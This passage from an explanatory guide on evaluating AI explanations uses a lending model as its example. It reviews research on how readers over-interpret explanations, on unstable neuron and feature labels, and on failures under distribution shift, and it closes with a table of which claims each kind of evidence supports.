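| The model itself, as a tree or a formula | 50% | The combined effect of several measurements |

Participants did much worse on the statements that the explanations left open. Their best result was 39 per cent, for the explanation that described a change, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. Many people who read that a patient with lower glucose and BMI would have been at low risk presumably concluded that these were the two most important measurements. For the bar chart and the model itself, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who saw that they couldn't draw one.

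Participants also found the two charts the easiest explanations to understand. Xuan and colleagues argue that easy explanations are more misleading, but their evidence is mixed. Participants recognised the limits of the explanation that described a change significantly better than those of the other three. But they did not recognise the limits of the full model, which they found hard, significantly better than those of the charts. Some people may also have been reluctant to answer "cannot infer". On average, participants chose it fewer than two times in eight, although it was the right answer four times.

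Even so, readers over-interpreted explanations that were both faithful and easy to follow. The problem also occurs outside AI. Phillips and colleagues cite research which found that most of the ways forensic scientists explain evidence to juries are misleading or easily confused.

Explanation B could cause the same problem. "Refused for postcode" is true of the lender's model, but a reader could take it to mean explanation C, that the neighbours had failed to repay their loans, which is false. An evaluator can check for this by including questions that the explanation doesn't answer, with "cannot tell" as an option. The report should reproduce the exact wording and layout users saw, because a different layout might lead them to different conclusions.

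### Which inputs they saw

An explanation can be correct for one case but not hold in general. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) gives the example of a model that classified a film review as positive. SHAP gave the word "memorable" a score of 0.48 and the word "for" a score close to zero. A reader might conclude that the model gives high scores to strongly positive words and ignores filler words.

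The researchers turned the first half of that impression into a testable rule that any word at least as positive as "memorable" gets a score of at least 0.48. The rule applied to 1.6 per cent of the words in the collection and was right about only 3.1 per cent of those. To make it right 90 per cent of the time, they had to lower the minimum score to −0.01, at which point the rule meant little more than that such words seldom count against a film. The impression about filler words was more accurate but still unreliable, since their scores were within 0.05 of zero only 64 per cent of the time.

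Zhou and colleagues also tested what people could learn from more cases. Rules based on a single review were usually poor and varied greatly with the choice of review. With ten reviews, only one of the informal approaches they tried produced a rule that was right more than 80 per cent of the time, and that rule covered only filler words. They then spent about three hours building a set of nine rules from 300 sentences. The set was correct for about 89 per cent of the words in new sentences, but the score ranges it predicted were so wide that a score picked at random would have fallen inside them about 74 per cent of the time.

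The lender's officers saw ten files, all from refused applicants. Of the 400 refusals in the records, 380 went to people with low incomes, so a random ten would have about a 60 per cent chance of including nobody with a high income. Because the officers saw no approvals, they also couldn't notice that the model had approved 20 people with low incomes.

#### Labels that change with the data

The same problem affects labels for the internal parts of a language model. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the ten sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron in the model BERT. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking an object out of a pocket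 or case.

Each of these patterns would have suggested a sensible label, and people could have rated all three highly. Across four collections of text, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences internally. Each collection occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together, so the ten most extreme sentences in almost any direction will have something in common. Random combinations of neurons produced recognisable patterns about as often as single neurons did. They therefore recommend testing a label on several collections.

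A label can also be too broad for the feature it describes. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling those that activated a feature, then checked whether the feature responded to them. Of 1,347 features with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those to a fifth or fewer. The failures were not due to poorly matched texts. People who didn't know where the texts came from judged 79 per cent of those that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of genuine examples.

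So about 94 per cent of these features responded to most similar texts. But Tian and colleagues had already removed about four-fifths of their sample by leaving out rare features and those that didn't respond reliably to shortened versions of their own examples, so the true share of unreliable features could be higher.

#### Unfamiliar inputs

An explanation that replaces part of a model with something simpler can agree with the model on familiar inputs but not on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small models to match opening and closing brackets, then simplified part of each model's computation by reducing some of its internal lists of numbers to as few as four dimensions. The simplified version made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets, but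 the two often disagreed on new arrangements, which the original handled almost perfectly.

Larger models have the same weakness. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* that sparse autoencoders and similar tools generally became less faithful when the model read a kind of text the tools had not been trained on, such as another language. They can reduce this loss of faithfulness by adjusting the tool's dictionary to the new text. An evaluator who doesn't make this adjustment should state which kind of text the tool was trained on.

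*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves a related result about explanations that can be used as rules for prediction. If such an explanation is wrong about a rare kind of input, a moderate increase in those inputs can make it much less accurate, even though the model hasn't changed. Suppose the lender starts advertising in prosperous streets with flagged postcodes. A quarter of its applicants now have high incomes and flagged postcodes, and the rest resemble its past applicants. Explanation A's output agreement falls from 96 per cent to 0.75 × 96 = 72 per cent. Explanation B's stays at 100 per cent because it predicts the decision correctly for every kind of applicant.

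An evaluator can look for such failures before the inputs change. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) recommends testing explanations on inputs where the supposed mechanism should still work but rival shortcuts should not. For the lender, these inputs are applicants whose income and postcode would lead to different decisions.

### How much a sample supports

Suppose the lender draws 50 past applicants at random, tests an explanation on each by changing their details and rerunning the model, and finds no failures. If the explanation failed for a share *p* of such applicants, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 5.8 per cent, so the lender can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 6 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives roughly the same limit. To lower the limit to 1 per cent, the lender would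 need 299 cases without a failure.

That limit applies only to applicants like those the lender sampled from. It does not cover business loans, applicants from another country, or next year's customers if they differ from past ones. It can also be misleading for groups within the sample. If only two of the 50 applicants were self-employed, the failure rate among self-employed applicants could be as high as 78 per cent at the same level of confidence.

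Jacovi and Goldberg suggest grading how faithful a method is instead of calling it faithful or unfaithful. Researchers could grade it for each model and task, since a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions. They could also grade it by region of inputs, such as a neighbourhood of similar cases or even a single case, so that a method that fails in some regions could still be used with confidence in others. Jacovi and Goldberg leave the exact measures to later researchers, but want those measures to show when an explanation is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice.

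Suppose a second lender's model decides by postcode for loans under £10,000 and by income for larger ones. "Refused for low income" is false as a general account of that model, but adding the condition "for loans of £10,000 or more" narrows the claim enough to make it true.

No condition of this kind can make explanation A true for the original lender. A table of output agreement by region would show 100 per cent agreement for applicants with low incomes and flagged postcodes, even though the explanation is false of them too. An evaluator who grades faithfulness by region therefore has to run interventions in each region.

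### Which version of the model

Suppose the lender retrains its model, and the new version refuses everyone with a low income and ignores postcodes. Explanation A is now true and B is false. The loan officers would probably still rate A about 6.1 and B about 3.8, because their ideas about lending haven't changed. Prediction tests and interventions would give different results, so the lender must repeat them after retraining and state which version of the model each result applies to.

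Some findings about a model's internals may carry over to related models, but *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theory of when they do. It reports an experiment on language models of four sizes, each trained several times from different random starting points. One simple component, which attends to the previous word, developed very consistently across starting points and at similar times in models of different sizes. This suggests that findings about basic components may carry over, but it doesn't show that a retrained lending model will use the same facts about applicants.

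### What the lender can conclude

After the user evaluation alone, the lender could write:

> In March, 100 of our loan officers read "refused for low income" on a screen beside the files of ten refused applicants. They rated the explanation 6.1 out of 7 on average for how much sense it made. We did not test whether it helped them with any task, and their ratings do not show how the model produces its decisions.

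After comparing the explanation with its records and running the interventions, it could add:

> The explanation is wrong about the March version of the model. In our tests, changing an applicant's income never changed the decision, but moving an applicant from a flagged postcode to an unflagged one changed it from refusal to approval. When we used the explanation to predict the model's decisions, it was right for 96 per cent of 1,000 past applicants, but wrong for all 40 whose income and postcode point to different decisions.

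Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, similarly match claims about language models to the evidence for them. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If researchers can predict refusals from one layer's activations, they can claim that the layer contains information about refusal, but not that it computes the refusal. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they can claim this effect for the conditions they tested. They cannot claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new ways of tricking the model.

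The table applies this approach to the other kinds of evidence an evaluator is likely to have. Each claim in the middle column also needs a statement of the conditions under which it holds.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports | Usual overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| High average rating | These users found the explanation sensible | The explanation is true of the model |
| Higher rating than a placebic explanation | These users preferred it to an empty statement | These users learned how the model works |
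| Better predictions of the model's output on random cases | The explanation helped these users predict similar cases | The model reasons as the explanation says |
| Better predictions on cases where rival explanations disagree | Users' predictions matched the model where the tested rivals would have failed | No other explanation fits |
| Better decisions with the explanation | It helped these users with this task | The explanation is faithful |
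| High output agreement | The explanation and the model usually give the same output on inputs like these | They reach it in the same way |
| A label that predicts when a feature is active | The label fits the feature on texts like these | The model uses the feature for what the label names |
| An output that changes when one input changes | That input affects the output in the cases tested | It is the only input that matters |
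| An output that changes when an internal part changes | That part affects the output in the cases tested | It is the mechanism behind the behaviour |
| Agreement between independent methods | What their explanations have in common is probably right | Every detail of each explanation is right |
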